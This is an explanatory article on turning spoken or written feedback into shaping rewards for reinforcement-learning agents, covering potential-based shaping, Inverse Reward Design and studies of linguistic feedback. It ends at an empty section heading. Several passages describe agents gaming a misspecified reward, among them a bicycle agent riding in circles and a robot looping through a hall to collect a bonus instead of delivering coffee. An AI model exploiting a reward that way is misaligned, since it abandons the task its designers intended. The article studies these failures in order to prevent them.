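# Using language models to turn spoken or written feedback into shaping rewards and extend them to unseen states

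## Shaping rewards, language feedback and unseen states

In reinforcement learning, a computer system called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards. Often the reward arrives only when the agent has finished the whole job, so designers add smaller rewards, called shaping rewards, to guide it along the way. Writing these by hand takes time and expertise. Instead, a person can watch the agent and say what it did wrong, and a language model can turn the comment into rewards. But a comment concerns one moment, while the agent needs a reward in every situation it might meet, including those nobody has commented on.

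### The basic terms

An invented case makes the vocabulary concrete. A robot carries coffee from the kitchen of a flat to its owner on the sofa. A *state* is the situation the robot is in at one step: where it stands, what it holds, what lies around it. An *action* is what it does next, say a step to the left. A *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. (When the agent is itself a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next piece of text.)

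The *task reward* defines success. Suppose it is 1 on the step when the cup reaches the owner and 0 on every other step. The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which adds up all the rewards to come and counts the later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step, r₂ the reward on the second, and γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a straight route of 40 steps earns a return of 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, while a detour of 50 steps earns about 0.61. So the best policy takes the straight route, which in this flat crosses a rug.

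### Why a reward at the end teaches slowly

A robot that doesn't know where the sofa is must first find it by chance. If success takes ten particular moves in a row and the robot picks each move at random from four, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt scores 0, whether the robot got stuck at the first door or stopped one step short of the sofa, so the robot can't tell from the scores which attempt came closer. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such tasks as inherently difficult to solve efficiently because an agent gets almost no feedback as it explores before reaching the goal.

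Even after an agent succeeds, it is hard to tell which of its actions earned the reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot arm that gets its reward only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. That single reward doesn't show which decisions in the sequence were good.

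Rewards that come only at the end don't always make learning slow. Developers commonly train chat models on human preferences by giving each whole answer a single score, and this works well. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this partly to how informative and accurate the score is, and partly to the training procedure, which converts the score into a denser signal. Chat models also start this training able to write a passable answer, while the robot above starts without a comparable ability.

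For the robot, a designer might add a small reward for each step towards the sofa. This is a *shaping reward*, F, added to the task reward, R. The agent trains on R + F, but in Bahrpeyma's account its designers still judge it on R alone. A badly chosen F can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In the standard example (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly. That failure prompted the work on potential-based shaping, a way of computing F that leaves the best policy unchanged.

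A *reward model* is a learned function that predicts the reward of a state, an action or a whole attempt. It can supply the shaping reward F or replace the task reward R. Bahrpeyma uses the word "shaping" only when the model supplies F, because the standard guarantees apply directly only when R stays in the sum. People often use the word more loosely, so it's worth checking whether a method that uses language feedback still has a separate task reward.

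### One remark and its readings

The robot crosses the rug with the coffee, and its owner says: "Not over the rug with that, go round."

A language model can parse this remark into rewards, labels or preferences that an algorithm can use. It can also ask a clarifying question and extend the resulting reward to states that the owner never saw.

Parsing the remark is harder than it looks, even if nobody disputes its meaning. The word "that" refers to the coffee, but only someone who knows the state can tell. The remark also contains no number, so the parser has to choose one. Suppose it chooses a one-off penalty for stepping onto the rug at step 20. With a penalty of 0.05, the straight route is still best and the robot keeps crossing the rug. The detour becomes best above about 0.08, so a penalty of 0.1 is enough to change the route. But if a chair blocks the detour, any penalty above about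 0.82 makes it best to leave the coffee in the kitchen. Her remark isn't enough to tell whether the owner would want that.

The penalty changes which route is best, as well as speeding up learning. The detour is worse if only delivery counts, but the owner would presumably prefer it, because she has just corrected the definition of success. Spoken feedback mixes hints about how to do a job with statements about what the job is, and a single sentence could often be either.

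Then there is the question of scope. At least three readings fit what the owner said. Reading A is never to cross this rug. Reading B is never to cross this rug with a drink. Reading C is never to carry a drink over anything that stains. They agree completely about the crossing that she watched, so hearing the same complaint about the same crossing ten more times would not separate them. Two situations that she has not seen do:

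| Situation | Reading A | Reading B | Reading C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee over the rug (the crossing she saw) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Dry towel over the rug | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| Coffee over the bedroom carpet | allowed | allowed | forbidden |

The table helps in choosing clarifying questions. "May I carry towels over it?" settles whether A is right, but a yes leaves both B and C possible. "Does the bedroom carpet count too?" confirms C if the answer is yes and leaves A and B possible if it is no. These two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the right reading, though the owner may find even two a lot for something as minor as a cup of coffee. Without an answer, the system must either assign some reward to the towel and the carpet or leave it at zero, which amounts to allowing both.

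### Kinds of unseen state

An unseen state is one that nobody had given feedback on when the designers or the model built the reward. Such states vary widely in difficulty.

In the mildest kind of unseen state, the robot is in a new position among familiar things. For example, it approaches the same rug with the same cup, but from the window side. Under all three readings of the feedback, it should not cross the rug, so the system only has to recognise a rug and a cup from another angle.

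A state can also contain a feature nobody mentioned, such as the towel or the bedroom carpet. Recognizing rugs better will not help in these cases, because the possible interpretations of the feedback differ on what the owner cares about. The right interpretation depends on her reasons, such as avoiding stains or perhaps wear on an old rug.

The whole task or environment can also be new. For example, the owner might move house and leave the rug behind, and the robot might now carry soup. Readings A and B no longer apply, since both are about "this rug", but Reading C still forbids carrying soup over a pale carpet. The broadest reading is therefore the most useful in a new home if it is right, but it also spreads the error furthest if it is wrong.

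A method can do well on new positions but fail on features the feedback didn't mention, so a claim that it generalises to unseen states means little unless we know which kind of state was tested.

### Where the problem comes from

Before large language models were available to help with the problem, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018) wrote in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* that human feedback is "tightly coupled with state information". When a trainer marks an action as good or bad, the system stores the mark with the state in which it was given, and the mark is of little use in any other state. They proposed that a sentence could apply more widely. For example, someone might say "I am dodging the obstacle that is coming up beside me" about one move in one place, but the same sentence fits many other situations.

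The longer version of the paper, Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), sets out the method. The researchers trained a translation network to take a sentence as input and reconstruct the state and action that it described. When the agent reaches a new state, the program goes through every stored sentence and every available action, and computes how probable the network makes that state and action given that sentence. It keeps the sentence with the best fit and turns the network's scores for each action under that sentence into advice, a probability Pr_lc(a) for each action a. The agent then combines the advice with Pr_q(a), the probability that its own experience suggests:

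Pr(a) = Pr_q(a) · Pr_lc(a) / Σ Pr_q(a′) · Pr_lc(a′)

where the sum runs over all actions a′. A temperature setting flattens the advice as training goes on, so the agent leans on the sentences at first and on its own experience later. The reward itself never changes. This is *policy shaping*, which acts on the choice of action, and so the paper is an ancestor of the methods that turn language into rewards without being one of them.

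Harrison and colleagues tested the advice in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic and water. The agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for dying and 1 for any other move. They collected moves on one map and tried the advice on three others, where obstacles filled 25%, 50% or 75% of the spaces. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns from the score alone, and with an agent that had the same example moves but no sentences. When every action worked as intended, both agents with language advice learned much faster than the other two. In a harder version, where one action in five went wrong, only the agents with language advice had settled on a policy for the 50% map after 25,000 games.

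A grammar built from human utterances generated all the training sentences. To imitate careless teachers, it applied the wrong rule 20% of the time in one data set and 40% in the other. (The 2018 abstract gives 60% and 80% as the rates of *incorrect* feedback, which looks like a slip.) In the version without failed actions, the agent trained on the noisier data set did better than the other on two of the three maps. Harrison and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted its training sentences and that the extra noise helped. The curves show results for the best of several temperature schedules. The paper describes no network for the agent that had no sentences, so some of the advantage over that agent may come from the network's ability to generalise rather than from the words.

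The unseen states here were mostly new positions among familiar things, since the network's input was only the three-by-three block of squares around the frog, and the new maps rearranged the same kinds of obstacle. The researchers say it is unclear whether the method would carry over to a different domain.

The Frogger experiment also avoided the problem of working out what a sentence means, because training paired each sentence with the state and action it described. When someone tells an agent "Not over the rug with that", nobody supplies that pairing. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called this a bootstrapping problem: how can one train a system to interpret feedback if it does not yet know how? Having people give numerical rewards instead does not solve the problem, because they are generally poor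 at it. They often reward steps on the way to the goal, and the size of the reward depends on how the agent has been behaving lately. For example, an owner may praise the first detour around the rug warmly and the tenth not at all, even though she still wants the agent to avoid the rug.

Their answer was to gradually expand the kinds of feedback a system can use. The system would start with forms that algorithms can already use, such as demonstrations or choices between two attempts, and learn from those to interpret richer forms, such as natural language. If a system could translate what people say into the rigid format that a reward model trains on, people could give feedback much more efficiently.

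Leike and colleagues also wanted the reward model to be accurate in states the agent has never visited, so that it could guide the agent towards good outcomes it hasn't found and away from bad ones. Learned models usually predict well only on inputs like those in their training data, and the researchers acknowledged that they had no principled solution in view. They suggested that language might help, since a person can describe a bad outcome before it happens. They also suggested that a reward model with good estimates of its own uncertainty could refer hard cases to a human. They outlined all three jobs but reported no experimental results for them, and they stated plainly that success was not guaranteed.

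A language model can now serve as the interpreter. Because it was trained on a great deal of text, it can interpret the owner's remark at once, without any demonstrations from her. That eases the bootstrapping problem, but it does not close what Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, call the grounding gap, the distance between words and the states, actions and rewards they are meant to refer to. They point out that a more detailed description does not necessarily narrow this gap. The owner could add that the rug is Persian and belonged to her mother, and the robot would still not know whether her remark applies to towels. A language model would probably guess B or C, because people who mention rugs and coffee together are usually worried about stains. That may well be right for most owners. If this owner is worried about wear, though, the robot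 will carry towels over the rug every day, and further training on the same reward will only make it better at doing so, which is a mild case of over-optimisation.

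## Theory: what shaping guarantees and what feedback implies for unseen states

A robot that earns extra rewards along the way may do better by collecting them than by finishing the job. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a way to compute the extra rewards that prevents this, even if a language model supplies the numbers for the computation and gets most of them wrong. The guarantee requires a correct task reward, though. When a person's remark is the only statement of what the job is, there is no separate task reward, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The result then depends on how much the robot can infer about other situations from a remark about one crossing of one rug.

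### A bonus worth more than the coffee

Suppose a language model guesses that the way from the kitchen to the sofa leads through the hall, and writes a bonus of 2 for each entry to the hall. Delivering the coffee is worth 10 here, and the discount γ is 0.9 to keep the sums short. The robot can enter the hall on its first step and deliver the coffee seven steps later, which earns

2 + 0.9⁷ × 10 ≈ 6.8

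Or it can step into the hall, step back out, and go on doing that for ever. It then collects the bonus on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on:

2 + 0.9² × 2 + 0.9⁴ × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5

So the best policy under this reward never delivers any coffee, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner. The reward for Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had the same fault. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that they had rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but not punished it for driving away, so it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

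### Paying for changes in a score

The cure is to charge the robot for leaving the hall as well as paying it for arriving. Ng, Harada and Russell give every state a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and compute the shaping reward from the change in the score:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state the agent leaves, a is its action, and s′ is the state it reaches. Their theorem is that adding F to the task reward R does not change the set of best policies.

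If Φ(hall) = 2 and Φ = 0 everywhere else, entering the hall gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8. Leaving it gives 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2, which is discounted to −1.8 because it comes one step later, so each loop sums to zero. Staying in the hall doesn't help either, since each step there gives −0.2, and if the robot never leaves, the discounted penalties add up to −1.8 and cancel the reward for entering. The coffee run also gets zero from the shaping, but it keeps the 4.8 for the delivery, so the robot delivers the coffee.

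The same cancelling happens on any path and with any scores. Write out the shaping rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second against the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

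If the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these approaches zero as T grows. The second depends on where the robot started, which its actions can't change. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies keep the same ranking. Klassen notes that a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

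The γ in F is easy to forget. If the program omits it and gives a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each loop through the hall yields a net discounted reward of 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2, so the agent is again rewarded for going in circles.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As Bahrpeyma puts it, no other form of shaping reward is guaranteed to be safe for every possible environment. Another kind of bonus may well be harmless in a particular flat, but someone has to check. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which tests rewards written by a language model, claims no guarantee for them and warns that even a bonus given only once can change which path is best. Suppose the robot can deliver the coffee through a side door on its sixth step. That route is worth 0.9⁵ × 10 ≈ 5.9, against 4.8 through the hall. A one-time bonus of 2 for visiting the hall raises the hall route to 6.8, so the robot takes the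 longer way even though it has no loop to exploit.

Some rewards outside the original formula are safe too. In a scheme by Forbes and colleagues (2024) that Bahrpeyma reviews, the program can give many kinds of bonuses as long as it subtracts each one before the attempt ends, scaled up to offset the discounting since the bonus was given. For example, it could give 2 for the hall on step 1 and subtract 2 / 0.9⁷, or about 4.2, on delivery at step 8. The scheme only works for tasks that end.

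### Where an attempt ends, and when the scores change

The original formula can cause problems when an attempt ends. If it stops at step N, the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) has not shrunk to zero, and it depends on where the robot ended up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ at the first exit and 100 + 10γ at the second, so it prefers the exit with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, as practically every γ in use is.

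His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends, including when it runs out of time. The last shaping reward then cancels the small rewards a robot has received for getting closer, so only the task reward determines whether the attempt was worthwhile. He had earlier suggested making the last shaping reward zero instead, but differences between the states just before the exits then cause the same problem.

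With a language model, it is easy to make the mistake of leaving Φ nonzero at the end of a task. When prompted to rate how close the robot is to finishing, the model will naturally give the finished state the highest score, so the program has to replace that score with zero. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses scores from a model that takes images as input, states that a value of zero at the end is the only requirement on Φ in tasks of limited length. The guarantee holds whether or not the scores are correct.

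The scores may also change during training, for instance after another remark from the owner. Earlier proofs assumed that a state's potential stays fixed. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the result to potentials that change, provided that the program subtracts the same number when the robot leaves a state as it added when the robot arrived. Suppose the model lowers the hall's score from 2 to 1 while the robot is standing there. The program added 2 when the robot came in, so it must subtract 2 when the robot leaves. If it subtracts only 1, the robot gains 1 point of reward by entering the hall and going back.

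Bahrpeyma warns that when a program stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, updating only the arrival score of a stored step breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both scores with the current Φ keeps the reward potential-based, but the agent is then solving a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it learns from them.

### When the language model's scores are wrong

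Suppose the language model has never had any feedback about the bedroom and gives it a high score, although the bedroom is a dead end. As long as the program follows the rules above, the best policy still delivers the coffee. This is about as strong as a guarantee for unseen states can be, because it holds even if the model generalises wrongly or not at all.

A wrong potential Φ makes learning take longer. Bahrpeyma sets out a result by Wiewiora (2003) that explains why. For an agent that keeps a table of the return it expects from each action in each state, training with Φ is equivalent to training without shaping but filling the table with Φ at the start. This holds for the usual ways of choosing actions, but not in general for neural networks. A wrong Φ is therefore a wrong first guess, which the agent must correct through experience. The robot keeps checking the bedroom for a sofa and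 lowers its estimate a little each time it finds none, until the bedroom no longer looks attractive.

At the other extreme, Φ could equal the best return obtainable from each state. The optimal value of every state then becomes zero, which Klassen points out makes learning easy. This suggests asking a language model to estimate the best return from each state. In the grid world from the 1999 paper, an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and each step gives a reward of −1, so a reasonable Φ is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates that return.

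How much a mediocre Φ speeds up or slows down learning is mostly an empirical question. Bahrpeyma finds only partial theoretical results on learning speed, each tied to a particular method. He also cites neural network experiments by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding the same constant to every state's potential improved the results, although in the idealised theory it should have no effect.

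### What the guarantee does to a correction

Unlike a guess about the hall, the owner's "Not over the rug with that, go round" is something potential-based shaping handles badly. Suppose the program encodes the remark as Φ(rug) = −100, with γ = 0.99. The robot gets a shaping reward of −99 for stepping onto the rug and +100 for stepping off, which is worth 99 after one step's discount. The two cancel, so the robot keeps crossing the rug with the coffee. Even a penalty of a million would cancel in the same way, because the theorem guarantees that the original best policy stays best, even when the owner wants to change it.

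The system therefore has to sort hints from corrections first. A hint such as "It's quicker through the hall" belongs in the potential Φ, because a wrong potential can slow learning but does not change which policy is optimal. A correction such as "Not over the rug" belongs in the task reward R, and the shaping guarantee does not cover mistakes in R. If the parser misreads the remark as a ban on crossing any floor covering, potential-based shaping will preserve the optimal policy for that mistaken ban.

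Many systems that learn from feedback have no task reward R separate from the learned reward. Bahrpeyma counts the usual training of chat models among them, and notes that invariance with respect to the original task is then undefined unless someone explicitly links that task to the learned reward.

### Subgoals written by a language model

A job with several stages doesn't suit a single score for "how close to done". Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model write a list of subgoals and then estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the current one. A separate test, called Done, decides when a subgoal is complete and moves the agent on to the next. Done can rely on signals from the environment, a trained classifier or the language model itself. The potential is the model's estimate multiplied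 by a constant c, and it now depends on the subgoal g as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They apply the 1999 theorem by treating the pair (s, g) as the state. Their proposition is that any bounded Φ leaves the best policies unchanged, under any rule for switching subgoals that depends only on s and g. However wrong the model's estimates are in any state, at worst they slow learning. They contrast this with Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward freely as code, so a bad answer can change which policy is best.

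The proposition requires a bounded potential, so the program forces every answer into the range from 0 to 1. Hounwanou and colleagues warn that if more than about 1% of the answers are malformed or out of range, the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based. The potential must also have a single value for each state-subgoal pair. The algorithm scores each state twice, once when the agent arrives and again when it leaves. If the model gives 0.6 the first time and 0.7 the second, the terms don't cancel. Storing and reusing the first answer would fix that.

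A more serious problem arises when the subgoal changes. When the robot arrives at a state that completes a subgoal, the formula adds that state's score under the old subgoal. When the robot leaves, the formula subtracts the state's score under the new one. The proof cancels these two terms as though they were equal. In the flat with the side door, with γ = 0.9 and c = 2, suppose the plan reads "enter the hall, then hand over the cup". Entering the hall completes the first subgoal, so Φ is 2. Under the second subgoal the hall might score 0.2, which makes Φ 0.4. The difference adds 0.9 × (2 − 0.4), or about 1.4, to the return for the hall route. That raises it from 4.8 to 6.2, above the 5.9 for the side door, so the plan has changed the best policy. Scoring the arrival under the new subgoal g′, as in γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), makes the terms cancel again.

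Their numerical check couldn't have caught this, because the subgoal never changes in it. It uses three states in a row, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last, a penalty of 0.1 for turning back, and γ = 0.9. The best policy stayed the same under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. The other gap, which Grześ found, does show up in their results. With Φ = 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy fell by 0.19, where the theorem predicts a fall of 1. The missing 0.81 is the discounted potential of the final state, which they had not set to zero. This didn't change the best policy in their example, but it can. If the final state has a potential of −2 and the other two have 0, finishing is worth −0.72 and moving back and forth between the first two states forever is worth −0.47, so the agent does better by never finishing. Estimates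 between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so with a language model the more likely danger is a high score for a final state that isn't the goal.

It is still unknown whether the scheme helps an agent learn. Hounwanou and colleagues ran one pilot, on a puzzle where the agent must use a key to open a door, and they switched the shaping off (c = 0) because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent with subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of attempts and an ordinary one in 28.1%, over three runs each. The intervals overlap and both agents trained for about a sixteenth of the usual time, so the comparison is weak evidence. A more informative result is that no subgoal counted as complete in any run, because the model wrote steps like "Turn left to face the wall" while the Done test checked for phrases like "unlock the door".

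They also checked the plans separately on 20 tasks. The model covered 54.8% of the subgoals a person had written and added 5.3 superfluous ones per plan. Under the formula as printed, the agent could earn a small reward for completing each superfluous subgoal.

### What a remark implies where nobody made one

Potential-based shaping lets a designer ignore the model's errors in unseen states as long as R is right. For the rug, R is exactly what nobody knows. Three readings of the owner's remark are still in play: never cross this rug (A), never cross it with a drink (B), and never carry a drink over anything that stains (C). Bayes' rule gives the probability of each after the remark:

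P(reading | remark) ∝ P(remark | reading) × P(reading)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of the reading before she spoke. Suppose the priors are 10% for A, 30% for B and 60% for C. She is equally likely to object to coffee crossing the rug under all three readings, so the middle factor is the same for each, and the probabilities after her remark are still 10%, 30% and 60%. The remark ruled out the possibility that she doesn't mind, but any preference among the three readings has to come from something else.

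Her adding "with that" is weak evidence against reading A, which she could have expressed without those words. Similarly, someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Such inferences also rely on prior knowledge, in this case about how people choose their words. The inference from "with that" is weak because people say it without giving the towel much thought.

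Some uncertainty of this kind is harmless. By the theorem about potentials, two rewards that differ only by a potential-based term have the same best policies in every environment, so watching perfect behaviour can't distinguish them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result of Ng and colleagues by working out the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. It also discusses how combining several sources of data can remove some of the ambiguity. The differences between the three readings are not harmless, because the readings recommend different routes for a towel.

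The 60% for reading C was made up. A language model could supply such a number, which the feedback doesn't contain, and would have some basis for it if it was trained on a great deal of writing by people who own carpets. We would need experiments to find out whether its numbers are any good.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to rewards that a designer writes down. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't account for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. She chose it because it works in the places she had in mind, so the robot should trust it there and be unsure about it elsewhere.

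They describe a path by its *features*, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and a reward by a list of weights w, one for each feature. Alice writes the weights w̃, which form a proxy reward, for a training environment M̃. They assume that she is more likely to write a given proxy the better the resulting behaviour in M̃ serves her true wishes. Turning that around with Bayes' rule gives the probability that w is what she really wants:

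P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here φ̃ lists the average feature totals that the robot produces in M̃ when it follows the designer's proxy, and w·φ̃ is how good that behaviour would be if w were her true reward. β represents her competence as a designer. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ̃) over all the proxies she could have written, which prevents a reward from being judged more likely just because it rates every behaviour highly. P(w) is the prior over w.

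The training environment has no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever proxy Alice writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w). The formula therefore gives the prior for that weight. The same is true of towels on the rug. However, a prior can link the weights. If people who dislike coffee on rugs usually dislike it on carpets too, learning about one shifts the estimate for the other. A language model would have to supply links of this kind.

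Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, the test maps were 5% lava, and the measure was the share of runs in which the robot hit a lava square. There were four set-ups:

- The robot has a separate feature for lava, and Alice's weight on it is arbitrary because it never mattered in training.
- The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. In the test, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other, so the robot can collect reward for reaching a target that isn't there.
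- The robot sees only 50 raw measurements per square, and a linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target turns them into a reward.
- The robot sees the same raw measurements, but a classifier first labels each square as grass, dirt or target, and the reward depends on the label.

The robot that used the posterior avoided lava substantially better than the one that took the proxy literally. It did about as well with raw measurements as with clean features, even though nobody had defined lava for it. Every method did worse with the classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square "target". The robot that used the posterior had a harder inference problem, because it had to infer both a reward that fitted behaviour planned on the labels and how uncertain to be about that reward.

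This is a good result for a toy world, but no actual designers took part, and in the first two set-ups the program picked the proxy at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with people for later. They also left for later the possibility that designers make systematic mistakes, which their model of Alice doesn't allow for.

### Planning for the worst case, and what it costs

Knowing that it is unsure doesn't by itself make a robot careful. If it maximises its average reward over all the weights that it considers possible, it behaves exactly as if the average weights were certain. The Lavaland robot therefore drew a sample of possible weights and chose the path ξ that does best under the least favourable of them, where φ(ξ) is the path's feature totals:

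ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ) ]

In a stricter version, the robot looks for the least favourable weights separately at every step. This version worked much better in a preliminary comparison, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that sampling explains why. If the robot judges whole paths, a single sampled w must give a low reward to every type of square at once. If it judges each step separately, it is enough for some sample to give a low reward to lava.

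Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, which ordinary planning doesn't. The robot judges how bad a path is under each possible reward by comparing it with that point, so moving the point can change which path it picks. Of the three reference points tested, the average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps still offered paths much like the training ones. These settings were chosen before the main experiment by seeing what worked in Lavaland, so a different environment may well need different ones.

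The coffee robot can use the same rule. As before, γ = 0.99 and a delivery is worth 1, so a 40-step route over the rug is worth 0.68 and a 50-step detour is worth 0.61. In this example, a forbidden crossing also carries a penalty of 0.1 at step 20. For the dry towel, the worst case is reading A, which lowers the value of the direct route to 0.59, so the robot takes the detour. For coffee and the bedroom carpet, assuming routes of the same length, the worst case is reading C, and the robot again takes the detour. If the owner meant B, both detours are unnecessary, and if she meant A or C, one of them is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid "a giant pot of gold".

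Averaging over the readings gives different behaviour. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot should carry the towel straight across unless it puts the probability of reading A above about 78%. With a penalty of 0.5, that threshold falls to about 16%. Under the invented priors of 10%, 30% and 60% and the higher penalty, the robot would take the towel over the rug and keep the coffee off the bedroom carpet, which is probably what most people would do. With the lower penalty, it would cross both the rug and the carpet. The language model therefore has to get both the probabilities and the size of the penalty right, though the remark contained neither.

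Both ways of planning consider only the readings on the list. The owner might have meant "not today" because the rug came back from the cleaner's this morning, but a robot choosing between A, B and C will never infer that, however cautious it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one.

*Inverse Reward Design* predicts that follow-up questions to the designer will be key to using the posterior over reward functions well. Caution makes these questions more necessary, because a robot that always goes around a towel on the rug never learns how its owner would react if it didn't. Even if the detour is unnecessary, the robot will keep taking it unless it asks or the owner happens to mention it.

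## Studies with people: turning free comments into rewards

People rarely give feedback as numbers, so a program must convert their words into numbers before a robot can plan for either the average or the worst reading of a remark. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives three examples of what someone might tell a household robot about where it charges its battery. "Great job" is *evaluative* feedback, which judges what the robot did. "You should have gone to the living room" is *imperative* feedback, which names what the robot should have done instead. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is *descriptive* feedback, which concerns what the person likes in general.

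### Tone and target

Sumers and colleagues split every comment into a tone and a target. The tone, or *sentiment*, is a number, positive for praise and negative for criticism. The target is a list f of the features that the comment is about. For an evaluative comment, f contains the features of what the learner just did. For an imperative one, it contains the features of what the learner should have done, and for a descriptive one, the features that the person mentioned. A linear regression then looks for the weights w, the value of each feature to the teacher, that best explain the tones:

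sentiment = f·w + noise

To test this, they built a game for two players. A learner steered a robot among 20 coloured objects, five in each corner of the screen, and had eight seconds, enough for one corner. Each object was worth between −10 and 10 points. Its colour determined whether the value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was. Only the teacher could see the values, and the teacher could send chat messages after each of ten rounds.

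Suppose a teacher writes "The light-blue squares are high valued", which the program scores at +13. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 for every weight, and assumes a noise variance of 0.5. This single comment therefore moves its estimate for blue squares nearly all the way to 13. The new estimate is 13 × 25/25.5, or about 12.7, which is more than any shape in the game is worth.

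Praise is less specific. If the robot collected a pink square and a yellow triangle and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent" (+17), the regression can't determine which of them earned the praise, so it raises the value of both to about 16. A later complaint about yellow triangles would lower the triangle's value and raise the square's, because the regression must still fit the earlier praise.

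Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners. The *literal* learner uses VADER, a program that scores the tone of social media posts, together with a classifier for the kind of comment and a list of search patterns for words such as "magenta" or "top left". The *pragmatic* learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a message with no detectable tone, such as "pink circles", as mild praise. And whenever a teacher mentions some features, it lowers its estimates for all the others, because it assumes the teacher would have mentioned anything worth collecting. The *neural* learner is a small network that predicts the weights directly from the words and the robot's behaviour, without rules or word lists. It was trained on 388 rounds played by pairs of people.

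Then 148 new participants each taught one of the three learners live. The score is the percentage of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Live teachers | Replayed messages from human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The human learners had an advantage over the programs because only they saw their score after each round. That makes the pragmatic learner's 42.8 impressive for a program that uses a handful of rules. Learners with a live teacher also improved faster from round to round than those that received old messages, presumably because a live teacher responds to what the learner has just done.

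The two assumptions helped most with descriptive messages. In a separate test, the learners received randomly chosen messages from the human games and then played 100 levels that no teacher had commented on. With descriptive messages alone, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. These levels put familiar shapes in new arrangements, so they are the mildest kind of unseen state.

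The second assumption probably would not work outside the game. Sumers and colleagues chose its strength by testing values in the game, which has nine kinds of object and a teacher who mostly names the good ones. If someone told a coffee robot "Not over the rug with that, go round", the same assumption would make it also mark down the hall, the lamp and the sofa it is supposed to reach. The neural learner has a different weakness that matters for complaints like this one. It mishandled descriptions with a negative tone, which were rare in its training data.

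### Why descriptions carry further than instructions

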